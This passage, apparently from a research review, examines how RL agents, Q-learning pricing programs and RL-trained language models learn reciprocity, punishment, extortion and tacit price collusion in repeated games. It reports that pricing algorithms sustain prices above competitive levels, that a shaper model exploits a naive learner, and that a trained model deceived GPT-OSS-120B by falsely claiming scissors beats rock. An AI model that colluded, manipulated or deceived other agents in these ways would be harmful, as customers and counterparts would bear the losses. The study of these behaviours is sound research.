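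The finished agents are conditional cooperators, but they probably don't behave like tit-for-tat. Partway through training, they were already getting other learners to cooperate while defecting heavily against random policies that did not resemble tit-for-tat. The best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to defect in every round, so an agent that is good at finding best replies will exploit such a partner. The agents also don't need commitment, because although extorting a partner in the opening rounds can lower their reward at first, they have plenty of time left in the game to recover it.

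Two features of the set-up may have helped. First, every game lasts exactly 100 rounds. Two perfect players would reason backward from the known last round and defect throughout, but Weis and colleagues considered 100 rounds long enough for networks this small to treat the game as endless. A network that kept better count might defect near the end. Second, the experimenters supply the random policies, which never learn and stay in the pool however badly they do.

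### Not knowing whose side the partner is on

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, varied the partners by changing the agents' rewards. In about half of the two-player training games, each agent received only its own reward. In the rest, each received a randomly weighted mixture of both players' rewards. Each agent saw only a noisy version of these weights, and the amount of noise differed between the agents. One player might therefore know that the two shared an interest, while the other had to infer this from its partner's behaviour. Baker then tested the agents on the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with purely selfish rewards and no uncertainty.

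Agents trained only on selfish rewards always defected. Those trained with randomly shared rewards cooperated with copies of themselves, and over ten runs they defected more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. In a three-player version, an agent sat out until the last round while the other two played each other. It then usually defected against a player it had seen defect and cooperated with one it had seen cooperate, although it had never played either before. Results were much weaker in Baker's harder test, where an agent had to track two reputations over several rounds.

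Unlike the Reciprocators described earlier, Baker's agents got no bonus for returning favours or punishing defectors. But the design does supply what ordinary training lacks, which is partners who cooperate for reasons of their own. In Baker's game, cooperating costs a player 2 and gives the other player 4. Suppose an agent puts weight w on its own reward and 1 − w on its partner's. It gains by cooperating, whatever the partner does, if

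4(1 − w) > 2w,

that is, if w is below two thirds. With the weights drawn as Baker drew them, this holds in three quarters of the games with sharing, or about three eighths of all two-player training games. So a good deal of the cooperation in training was simply the most rewarding thing to do. The noise then gave the agents a reason to make their cooperation conditional, because a partner's behaviour was evidence of whether the two shared rewards.

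Reciprocity depended on the details of this arrangement. When both agents saw the same noisy weights, they learned to defect. When each saw its own noisy version but both versions were equally reliable, the agents cooperated, but often kept cooperating with an opponent that always defected. With equally shared rewards and no noise, reciprocity never appeared. Baker also found it important that a tenth of the opponents in training were older versions of the agents. In two other grid games, Harvest and Cleanup, uncertainty made no difference and random sharing was enough for cooperation, so those results provide little evidence about reciprocity. Uncertainty did help in Oasis, a simulated survival game with enough food for only two of the three agents. Agents trained with it were better at forming a pair and keeping the third away from the food. Overall, Baker's agents seem to have learned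 reciprocity because the environment made it sensible, rather than because it was programmed into them.

Interestingly, the behaviour still carried over to the selfish test, where an agent that cooperates with a constant cooperator gets 2 a round when it could get 4 by defecting. In training, it could not be sure that a partner would tolerate being exploited. Defecting against a constant defector requires no sacrifice because it is the best reply anyway, so these tests are evidence of reciprocity but not of commitment.

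### A forced price cut

Economists have studied the same question in markets, where cooperation between sellers hurts customers. Two firms both do well if they keep prices high, but each can earn more for a while by undercutting the other. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects the other to respond to a cut.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of Q-learning programs set prices for simulated customers. In each period a program chooses one of 15 prices after seeing both firms' previous prices, which makes 225 possible situations. If it charges price a in situation s and earns profit π, it updates its estimate of what that choice is worth:

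Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor, which was 0.95 in the main experiment. The programs choose prices at random at first and experiment less over time. They don't communicate, and they start with no information about the market.

This game has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. With the study's demand formula, the competitive price is about 1.47 and gives each firm a profit of about 0.22. The monopoly price is about 1.93 and gives each firm 0.34. If one firm charges the monopoly price and the other makes the most profitable one-period cut, to about 1.66, the firm that cuts its price earns 0.41 and the other earns only 0.20.

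Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 sessions for each. On average, the pricing programs' profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In the setting they studied most closely, the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues let the programs settle and then forced one to cut its price for a single period, as in the forced-defection test for the prisoner's dilemma. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. From a price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 however large the forced cut had been. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lowered the discounted profits of the firm that made it. No program punished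 forever, as grim trigger does. Calvano and colleagues point out that random experiments would sooner or later have set off such a punishment and trapped both firms in it.

They also noticed that a small forced price cut led both programs to price even lower in the next period before prices recovered. They took this as further evidence of punishment, because a system drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to overshoot like this.

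### High prices without a threat

High prices can also come from poor learning. A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the action it takes, so its estimates of other actions can stay out of date for a long time. Suppose two Q-learners play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no memory of the last round, so neither can punish the other for defecting. While both defect, each one's estimate of defection falls. If it drops below their estimate of cooperation, both switch at about the same time. Each then estimates cooperation highly because the other is cooperating too. When they occasionally try defecting, they learn that it yields more, both go back to it, and its estimated value falls again.

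The two learners make the same mistake at the same time, which keeps bringing them back to cooperation, although each would gain by always defecting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) credits this explanation to Banchio and Mantegazza, who call the effect spontaneous coupling. The paper itself proves that Q-learning firms can lock in high prices through incomplete learning. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), earlier work found that such outcomes depend on a low exploration rate, on updating only the chosen action, and on how often the programs' actions match.

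In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call high prices genuine collusion if a threat of punishment sustains them, and spurious collusion if the pricing programs have missed a chance to earn more. One way to tell the two apart is to give the programs no memory, which makes threats impossible. The researchers did this in a market where the product costs 1 to make and the monopoly price is 2. Programs that explored at random settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Other programs didn't explore at random but started with estimates of each price's earnings that were far too high. They tried each price in turn because the untried ones still looked better. These programs settled well above cost even without memory, so threats can't have sustained their prices.

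The other way is to make the programs impatient by lowering the discount factor, so that future punishment hardly affects their choices. Programs with inflated starting estimates still kept their prices high. Programs that explored at random priced competitively when the discount factor was low and raised their prices only as it increased. This is how collusion sustained by threats should behave, and when the programs were patient, the researchers again saw price cuts followed by punishment.

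Inflated starting estimates can also lead to a policy that actually punishes. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* analyzes two copies of a program that remember one round, share a single table of estimates, and begin by always defecting. Mutual defection lowers the estimated value of defecting again until cooperating after mutual defection looks better. The programs then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which also lowers the estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation. Once that value has fallen far enough, they cooperate after mutual cooperation as well, and the resulting policy is Pavlov. With suitable payoffs and enough patience, Pavlov is a best response to itself, so the programs need the inflated estimates only to reach it.

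These learners can't settle on tit-for-tat. When players are patient, a tit-for-tat player facing another one earns less by retaliating after a single defection than by forgiving it, and a Q-learner takes whichever action it estimates to be worth more. If its estimates are accurate, it can learn a punishment only if punishing is also its best available action, as in Pavlov or grim trigger, and not if punishing requires commitment. The same seems to hold for a pricing program in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), where Q-learning converged to a rule that punishes a deviation for one period and then returns to cooperating. Competitors earn more by colluding with the program than by undercutting it.

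### Whether the punishment deters

The response to a forced price cut was the main evidence that pricing programs had learned to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated this test with 1,024 pairs trained in the market from the 2020 study and found the same pattern. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier level or price cycle in 98%. They then froze the policies and ran further tests.

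When they forced one program to raise its price, the other responded as if it had been undercut, dropping its price from an average of 1.78 to about 1.51. Both programs then returned to their earlier prices. Epivent and Lambin had found the same thing in earlier work. This is odd if the aim is to discourage price cuts, but it doesn't rule out punishment, since punishing every departure from an agreed price, including an increase, can also protect it.

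Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put more weight on another finding. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 possible situations led back to the same price or cycle of prices. The return after a cut is therefore weak evidence of punishment, because these programs would have returned after any disturbance. But this finding, too, is compatible with punishment. Two Pavlov players also return to mutual cooperation from every possible previous round, and Pavlov can still make defection unprofitable.

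Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a forced one-period price cut usually lowers the firm's profits, as it did in 92% of pairs. In that test, however, the firm returns to its learned policy right after the cut, and that policy is poorly trained for situations that rarely came up. For a more telling test of whether a firm could have earned more, they calculated the best possible policy against each frozen partner, taking all of the partner's reactions into account. This policy raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average, and both programs were already playing a best response in only one pair.

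The 2020 study reported that about half of its sessions reached a Nash equilibrium, with average losses of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read those figures as covering only single price changes, after which the firm resumes its learned policy. Their programs also trained for a fixed two million periods instead of until they had settled. When the researchers trained five pairs to the original stopping rule, the best policy still gained 10.4%. The programs therefore respond to price cuts strongly enough to make a simple cut unprofitable, but not strongly enough to deter a competitor that planned further ahead. Prices seem to stay high partly because neither program ever tries the more profitable policy.

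The learned behaviour also depends more on the pair than on either program. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners and let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before partly recovering. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs without further learning, and the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. It fell just as far when both programs had previously settled on the same price, so disagreement about the price can't explain the drop.

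In another test, the programs faced a version of grim trigger that began by charging a high price, and 77% of them undercut it within four periods and never cooperated again. This is perhaps unsurprising, since each program had trained with only one partner. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained met thousands of different policies and had to learn how to respond to an unfamiliar one. Two tit-for-tat players from different training runs would also cooperate easily, but they have only one way to cooperate, whereas a pricing program has to learn which of 15 prices to charge in each of 225 situations.

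### Margins at German petrol stations

Simulations can't show what happens when real firms use pricing software. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning in particular for pricing. The programs in the 2020 simulations also typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle.

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), which studied German petrol stations from 2016 to 2018. Stations must report every price change to the authorities, so the researchers had detailed data for the whole country. They did not know which stations used pricing software, which became widely available in 2017, so they inferred it from sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They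 counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, most in mid-2017.

Comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading if better-run stations were more likely to buy the software. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict whether a particular station would. A decision at a brand's headquarters makes adoption easier for its stations, but it shouldn't depend on conditions at any one of them. They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin over the wholesale price by about 9%. Margins didn't change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted, but rose by about 38% if both did.

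The last figure is not very precise, since Assad gave it as 28% in an earlier version. The pattern has been more consistent. In the published article of the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) again report that margins rose only where all the stations had adopted the software, and they extend the result to areas with three stations. If the software merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the most likely explanation is that it weakened competition.

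In the 2021 version, Assad and colleagues also found signs of learned collusion. Where both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, margins began to rise only about a year later. By then, a station was more likely to respond to its rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This would fit programs having slowly learned a policy that makes undercutting pointless.

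A pricing program that responds quickly to a rival's price cut hasn't necessarily learned to retaliate, because a programmer may have written that rule. *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses detailed records of which Swedish petrol stations used which software. Three of the four major chains used rule-based programs from outside suppliers, and only a handful of stations used AI. Margins at the AI stations were somewhat lower on average. In areas with two stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did. In Germany, quick responses could also come from a price-matching policy that Shell, one of the largest brands, introduced in 2015, before the software spread.

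More market data of the same kind would not settle whether the pricing programs have learned to retaliate against price cuts. A policy includes what a program would do after histories that never occur, and those histories are missing from the data. If two stations keep their prices high for a year, the record looks the same whether each would retaliate against a cut or neither has discovered that a cut would be profitable. When cuts do occur, they are not randomly assigned, so a second station's cut may not be a response to the first. A fall in local demand may have led both stations to lower their prices, one slightly before the other.

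Someone with access to the software could run the missing experiments. Calvano and colleagues suggested in 2020 that competition authorities could obtain firms' pricing programs by court order and test them in a simulation of the market. The results with new partners suggest that an authority would need the programs of all the competing firms, because one firm's program might look competitive when tested against an unfamiliar opponent.

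## Language models trained on repeated games

A language model has some policy before it receives its first reward, because its weights have been fitted to an enormous amount of human text, some of it about the prisoner's dilemma. The agents in the earlier experiments started from random weights or a table of untested estimates. If a language model cooperates when someone prompts it to play, it may only be repeating what people have written about such games, and *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) considers a model likely to recognise a game that the prompt names. Reinforcement learning gives different evidence because it changes the model's weights according to the payoffs the model receives.

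In these experiments, a program describes the game and its history in a prompt, the model writes a reply, and the program converts the reply into an action. A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method that runs a group of games from the same starting conditions and uses their average return as the baseline. A model trained with GRPO is a naive learner.

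### Standard training removes cooperation

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues used GRPO to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each playing ten-round games against itself. One game was the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers left out its name and called the actions A and B to make the game harder to recognise.

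In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both know all the values. Each player requests a quantity of each item, and if the requests for an item exceed the supply, the players share it in proportion to their requests. The third game, Trust-and-Split, uses ten coins. A private rock-paper-scissors hand determines which player values each coin at 10 and which at 1, and the players exchange messages before making their requests.

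Dividing the coins has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. If both players always ask for all ten, each gets five, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other. The roles change at random, so each player averages 27.5. If the coins always went to the player who valued them more, each would average 50. But in any single round, asking for everything earns a player at least as much as asking for less.

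Every model ended up at about the greedy payoff in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them had started above it, so training removed their initial cooperation. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to ask for the maximum of every item. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other their hands honestly but still asked for all the coins. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) also found that two naive language models settled on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

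### Reciprocity from Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues then added the shaping term from Advantage Alignment, which favours helping the opponent when play has recently gone well for the agent. The model also played half its games against stored earlier versions of itself. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about seven billion parameters, eight times on each game. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the first-named player's payoff first.

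| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Cooperator, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment, cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |

In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy players were fixed scripts. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so its cooperators were models trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and its greedy players were models trained only on their own reward.

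The Advantage Alignment models cooperated fairly well with themselves and lost little to greedy players, though they took more than an equal share when playing with cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with a constant cooperator and lost out to a constant defector only in the first round. This is good evidence of reciprocity. The evidence about how they respond to a single defection is weaker because it comes from sample games. In one, the model defected after its opponent did and resumed cooperating once its opponent had.

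The researchers also froze the trained models and trained new naive learners against them. The learners came to cooperate and could not gain an advantage, so the frozen policies made cooperation worthwhile for an opponent that was still learning. In Trust-and-Split, the same kind of learner did much better against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, and began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. Sometimes the learner claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, had the same result.

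In the prisoner's dilemma, models trained with the full method averaged 2.96 points a round against themselves. If both players had defected in the tenth and last round, the average could not have exceeded 2.8, so they must usually have cooperated to the end, even though a player gains 2 points by defecting in that round. The training formula may explain this apparent commitment, because its shaping term favours helping the opponent as much in the last round as in earlier ones, although the opponent can no longer reciprocate.

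The method is still unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues trained another model, Olmo3 7B, on Trust-and-Split with the same prompt and settings, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The models were also sensitive to the answer format specified in the prompt. Without the shaping term, every run became greedy, even with the stored earlier versions as opponents. Making the term too strong caused a different problem because the term multiplies the two players' advantages. Two negative advantages give a positive product, so a model could increase the term by doing badly itself.

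Changing the reward, as researchers did with the Reciprocators, is a simpler way to get cooperation. The models trained on summed rewards earned 49.9 each in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum, but did badly against greedy players, as the table shows. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), instead rewarded a model in the iterated prisoner's dilemma for acting morally, judged either by its actions or by their consequences. They found that this could undo a selfish strategy the model had learned earlier. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training with moral rewards on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions in unrelated settings by up to 35%, but only if the training used iterated public goods games, where players contribute to a shared pot.

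### Leading another model's training

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the approach of M-FOS and SHAPER to language models and called the result ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters, and each replied with a single letter. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated its weights after every episode with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much one update can change the policy. As in the earlier methods, the shaper updated only at the end of the trial.

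Because gemma-2-2b-it lacks SHAPER's recurrent memory, ShapeLLM puts the history into the prompt. Both players saw the rules, the payoffs and the result of the previous round. The shaper also saw how often each outcome had occurred so far in the trial, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The learner did not see these counts, so it could hardly adapt within an episode, unlike the agents trained by Weis and colleagues.

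The table gives average rewards per round in games played after training. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the one hunting hare gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper, naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96, 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99, −0.99 |
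| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98, 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96, 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's reward changed | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88, 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Extortion can earn at most about 3.67 a round. The shaper earned more, 3.96, because it defected almost every round against a learner that almost always cooperated. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

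The learner would have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. Perhaps it didn't learn this because a model that almost always cooperates rarely tries anything else, so it gets little evidence that defecting earns more. The scores come from games played after the learner's updates had stopped, so they don't show how long it would have kept cooperating if training had continued.

In chicken, the learner does have good reason to swerve. A player who goes straight against a swerving opponent gets 3 and leaves the opponent 1, but if both go straight, each gets −5. Pairs of naive learners also ended up with one player swerving, but which one varied from run to run. The shaper got the learner to be the one who swerved by going straight more often early in training. Once the learner swerves, going straight is the shaper's best action, so the final arrangement needs no commitment.

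Both players gained in the stag hunt, where 90% of naive pairs had settled on hare. Both also gained in the modified prisoner's dilemma, but the researchers had raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which removed its incentive to exploit a cooperator.

The results held up fairly well when the researchers changed the opponent or the wording. They used different letters for the learner's actions to produce learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper averaged at least 3.95 against each type in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper averaged 3.50 and the learner 0.53. However, the researchers trained a new shaper each time, so these tests show that the training method works in varied conditions but don't show that a trained shaper can handle an unfamiliar opponent. The researchers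 also did not force a defection to see how either player would respond. A naive learner that saw outcome counts for the current episode still ended up in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so the extra information doesn't explain the shaper's success in that game.

### Forcing a price cut

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a trained language model punishes defection. Tran and Yu used GRPO to train several small models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, on the pricing game from the 2020 study of Q-learning programs. After training, they copied a running market, including the random draws still to come, and cut one firm's price by 10% for one period in the copy. The difference between the other firm's next price in the two versions is its response to the cut. A response of 1 means it matched the cut in full. A firm that maximised only its current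 profit would have a response of roughly 0.4.

The models learned different pricing strategies depending on their rival in training. Those trained against themselves learned to charge a fixed amount above cost, close to the competitive price, and did not respond to a rival's price cut. Others, trained against a tit-for-tat program that copied their last price, learned to keep prices high. When two copies of these models played each other, both charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But they didn't respond to a price cut either, and the firm that made the cut gained 0.39 of one period's competitive profit. Tit-for-tat never cuts its price first, so these models had learned to avoid punishment but had never faced a price cut they could punish.

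Tran and Yu also trained models against a rival that undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of all periods. These models learned to match the cuts. When paired with copies of themselves, they also usually charged twice their cost, and they earned almost the same profits as the pairs trained against tit-for-tat. In the first run, however, when one firm was forced to cut its price, the other matched the cut in full, and the firm that made the cut lost 0.18 of a period's profit as a result.

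The models had a more immediate reason to match price cuts, even though matching looks like learned retaliation. The cheating rival returned to the monopoly price after a cut whether or not anyone responded, so a model that copied the lower price one period later undercut the rival in turn. When two copies of a model play each other, the same habit punishes price cuts, but only weakly. Cutting the price by 10% was unprofitable in only four of nine runs, and narrowly so in two of those. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. When the researchers varied the size of the cut in the first run, cuts of up to 5% were profitable even though the other firm matched them, while a 20% cut lost money. The test is evidence of reciprocity but not of commitment, because the matching firm might have earned more by responding differently.

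A price war would have worked better against the cheating rival than matching its cuts. If the model answered a cut with a very low price, the rival stopped cheating for ten periods. Early in a game, this earned more than matching did, by about one period's competitive profit. No language model learned to do it unaided. In each run, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Q-learning programs, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs, but they needed 30 times as much experience.

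The researchers then replaced one response in ten with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the price war itself. All four Qwen3-0.6B models learned to start price wars on their own, in 30% to 58% of their responses to the cheating rival. But three of the four did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced price wars, such as early in a game or after a cut from the monopoly price. When the rival cut its price by 10% from the higher price that copies of a model charged each other, these three only matched the cut for one period, and the rival profited from it.

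The learned policies also depended on wording. When Tran and Yu added a reference price to the prompt, 12 of 19 trained Qwen3-0.6B policies charged that price instead of the one they had learned. Some pairs no longer charged high prices when all prices were multiplied by ten, a change that should make no difference to a firm that understands the market. The rivals in the main experiments were fixed programs or copies of the model, so the results don't show whether matching would continue against an independent opponent that kept learning.

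### Negotiating with unfamiliar partners

Training against one fixed opponent can teach a model that opponent's habits instead of a generally useful policy. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied this using Deal-or-No-Deal, a game in which two players with private values negotiate over books, hats and balls, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. They trained two copies of Qwen-3.5-9B together, with separate weights and rewards, and sometimes replaced one player with an earlier version of itself. They then froze the models and tested them on 1,000 new negotiations.

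One of the jointly trained models reached agreement with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had not encountered in training, in 98.4% of negotiations. A model trained directly against DeepSeek V4 Pro reached agreement in 86.4%. The directly trained model got slightly more from each deal (0.612 against 0.575), but the jointly trained model averaged more per negotiation when failures counted as zero (about 0.57 against 0.53). The gap in agreement rates was larger when each model negotiated with a copy of itself, at 71.9% for the jointly trained model and 46.2% for the other.

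*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a trained 30-billion-parameter model earned more than twice the rewards of much larger models in two-party bargaining, and kept its advantage against stronger opponents it had not met in training. However, training does not guarantee success against new opponents. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a model trained by self-play on a 50-round game of hide-and-seek won about 27 points a match against a simple Pavlov-like rule but lost 10 to 12 points a match against GPT-5.4.

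None of these three studies tests reciprocity. Hide-and-seek offers no gains from cooperation, and in Deal-or-No-Deal each negotiation is separate, so a player cannot reward or punish its partner in the next one. A player can still turn down a poor offer, though this leaves both players worse off.

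## Games in which each player wants a different agreement

Two players can both use tit-for-tat, and both gain from it. They can't both gain by refusing to yield. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses whether to swerve or go straight. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, used these payoffs, with the row driver's first:

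| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| Straight | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

Going straight is better than swerving only if the other driver swerves more than three quarters of the time. In each of the two equilibria without randomisation, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, and each driver prefers the equilibrium in which they go straight.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that an unconditional commitment doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma. It works very well in chicken, though. If one driver has visibly thrown the steering wheel out of the window, the other can only choose between payoffs of 0 and −30. But both drivers can reason this way, and Kokotajlo (2019) discusses the resulting rush to commit first in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. If both sides commit before either sees what the other has done, both have to carry out their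 threats. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* describes this outcome but disputes that agents would be under such pressure to commit quickly.

Commitment also helps anyone who makes threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of ransomware, which works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data after payment.

### Learning to refuse an unfair offer

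Hutter also used the small ultimatum game described earlier. The proposer either splits $10 equally or keeps $8. The responder can refuse only the unequal split, and if it does, both get nothing. If the responder accepts unequal offers with probability a, the proposer earns an average of 8a dollars from an unequal offer. An equal offer earns the proposer $5, which is more if a is below 5/8. A responder that refused often enough would get $5 instead of $2, but each refusal costs it $2.

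A naive responder learns to accept, because its gradient reflects only the reward it loses by refusing. A LOLA responder also accounts for the proposer's next update. Hutter found that this reverses the gradient for some combinations of policies, so the responder learns to refuse more often. Refusing is a commitment within a single game, since accepting would still earn more once the offer is made.

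The pressure to refuse may not last. Hutter's formulas imply that, as equal offers become nearly certain, the benefit of refusing shrinks faster than the loss. The responder would then gradually return to accepting unequal offers. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), Letcher and colleagues' modified version of LOLA, can't learn to refuse in this game because it prevents the shaping term from reversing the LookAhead direction, and a LookAhead responder always learns to accept.

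Results with other learners vary. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), ordinary reinforcement learning produced a proposer that made unfair offers and a responder that accepted anything. In *Decoding fairness* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues got fair offers from two Q-learners when the learners gave enough weight to past experience and future rewards. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes a set-up of this kind in which the players alternate between the two roles. A refusal can then influence how the partner behaves later, so it may be an investment rather than a commitment.

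Fair offers can also emerge when only the responder is rewarded for fairness. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), the proposer maximised only its own payoff while the responder also had a fairness objective, and offers became fair as that objective grew stronger. As with the Reciprocators, refusing an unfair offer may not reduce this responder's total reward.

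Language models can also learn to hold out. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang et al., 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on six negotiation and scheduling tasks. In one example, the model was buying an item listed at $275 and had a private target of $209. Before training, it opened at $209 and eventually paid the full $275. After training, it opened at $150, rejected an offer of $250 and settled at $190. Explicit rejections rose from at most 3% of the model's actions to about 14% in Deal-or-No-Deal and 20% in job negotiations.

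In job negotiations, the share of the model's messages containing phrases such as "final offer" and "non-negotiable" also rose from 2% to 43%. These phrases don't bind the model to anything, and they aren't a good measure of firmness. In Deal-or-No-Deal, a version trained by imitation used such language in 23% of messages and failed to reach a deal in 4.5% of games. The version trained by reinforcement learning used it in 2% of messages, yet it resisted poor divisions better and failed to reach a deal in only 0.5% of games.

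Reinforcement learning can also make a model less willing to walk away from a bad deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that this happened to a bargaining model because its reward was zero whether it rejected a bad deal or accepted one. The study suggests penalising deals that are worse than no deal.

### Choosing a learning rule for the tandem

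An agent that pushes too hard can still beat a more careful one. In the tandem game, two SOS learners keep the riders' combined force at 1, where the average loss is zero, while two LOLA learners push past it. Hutter used a version of LOLA that calculates the payoff after the opponent's predicted step exactly, instead of using the first-order approximation. If η is the step size that each learner assumes the other will take, two such learners settle at a combined force of

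(1 − 2η + 4η²) / (1 − 2η)².

When η is 0.1, this is about 1.31 and makes each rider lose 0.41 on average. The force grows without limit as η approaches one half.

Hutter then paired the two kinds of learner over 100 runs, and LOLA exploited SOS. This is probably because the SOS rider eases off once the combined force exceeds 1, while the LOLA rider keeps pushing until that force reaches about 1.31. Between those values, the LOLA rider gains at the SOS rider's expense.

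Two people choosing learning rules for this game therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if both choose SOS than if both choose LOLA, but each does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses. SOS has better convergence guarantees, but they don't give anyone a reason to use it against a competitor.

### Agents that can predict each other

Hutter's main experiments used single-round games between agents that could predict each other's behaviour. Each agent has four adjustable probabilities:

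- s, the probability of basing its action on a prediction of the opponent
- u, the probability of cooperating when it acts without a prediction
- c, the probability of cooperating after predicting cooperation
- d, the probability of cooperating after predicting defection

If the opponent cooperates with probability y, the agent cooperates with probability

x = (1 − s)u + s[cy + d(1 − y)].

The opponent's y depends on x in the same way, so one can solve the two equations together. Hutter capped s at 0.999 to keep the agents from predicting each other's predictions forever.

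These policies resemble memory-one policies, but they respond to a prediction of the opponent's action instead of its last action. The degree of reciprocity is s(c − d). The counterpart of tit-for-tat is εGroundedFairBot, a program Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε and otherwise copies the action it predicts.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Hutter used payoffs of 40, 30, 10 and 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 10 and raises the other's by 30, so cooperating more raises a player's payoff if the opponent's degree of reciprocity is above one third. From random starting policies, naive learners always ended up defecting. LOLA learners also defected when η was much smaller than their actual step size of 1, but nearly all pairs cooperated when η was about 3. Larger values made cooperation less reliable, although it remained the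 most common outcome. SOS gave similar results.

The cooperation that LOLA agents learn here involves commitment, because the game has only one round and an agent would earn more by defecting once its opponent has made its prediction.

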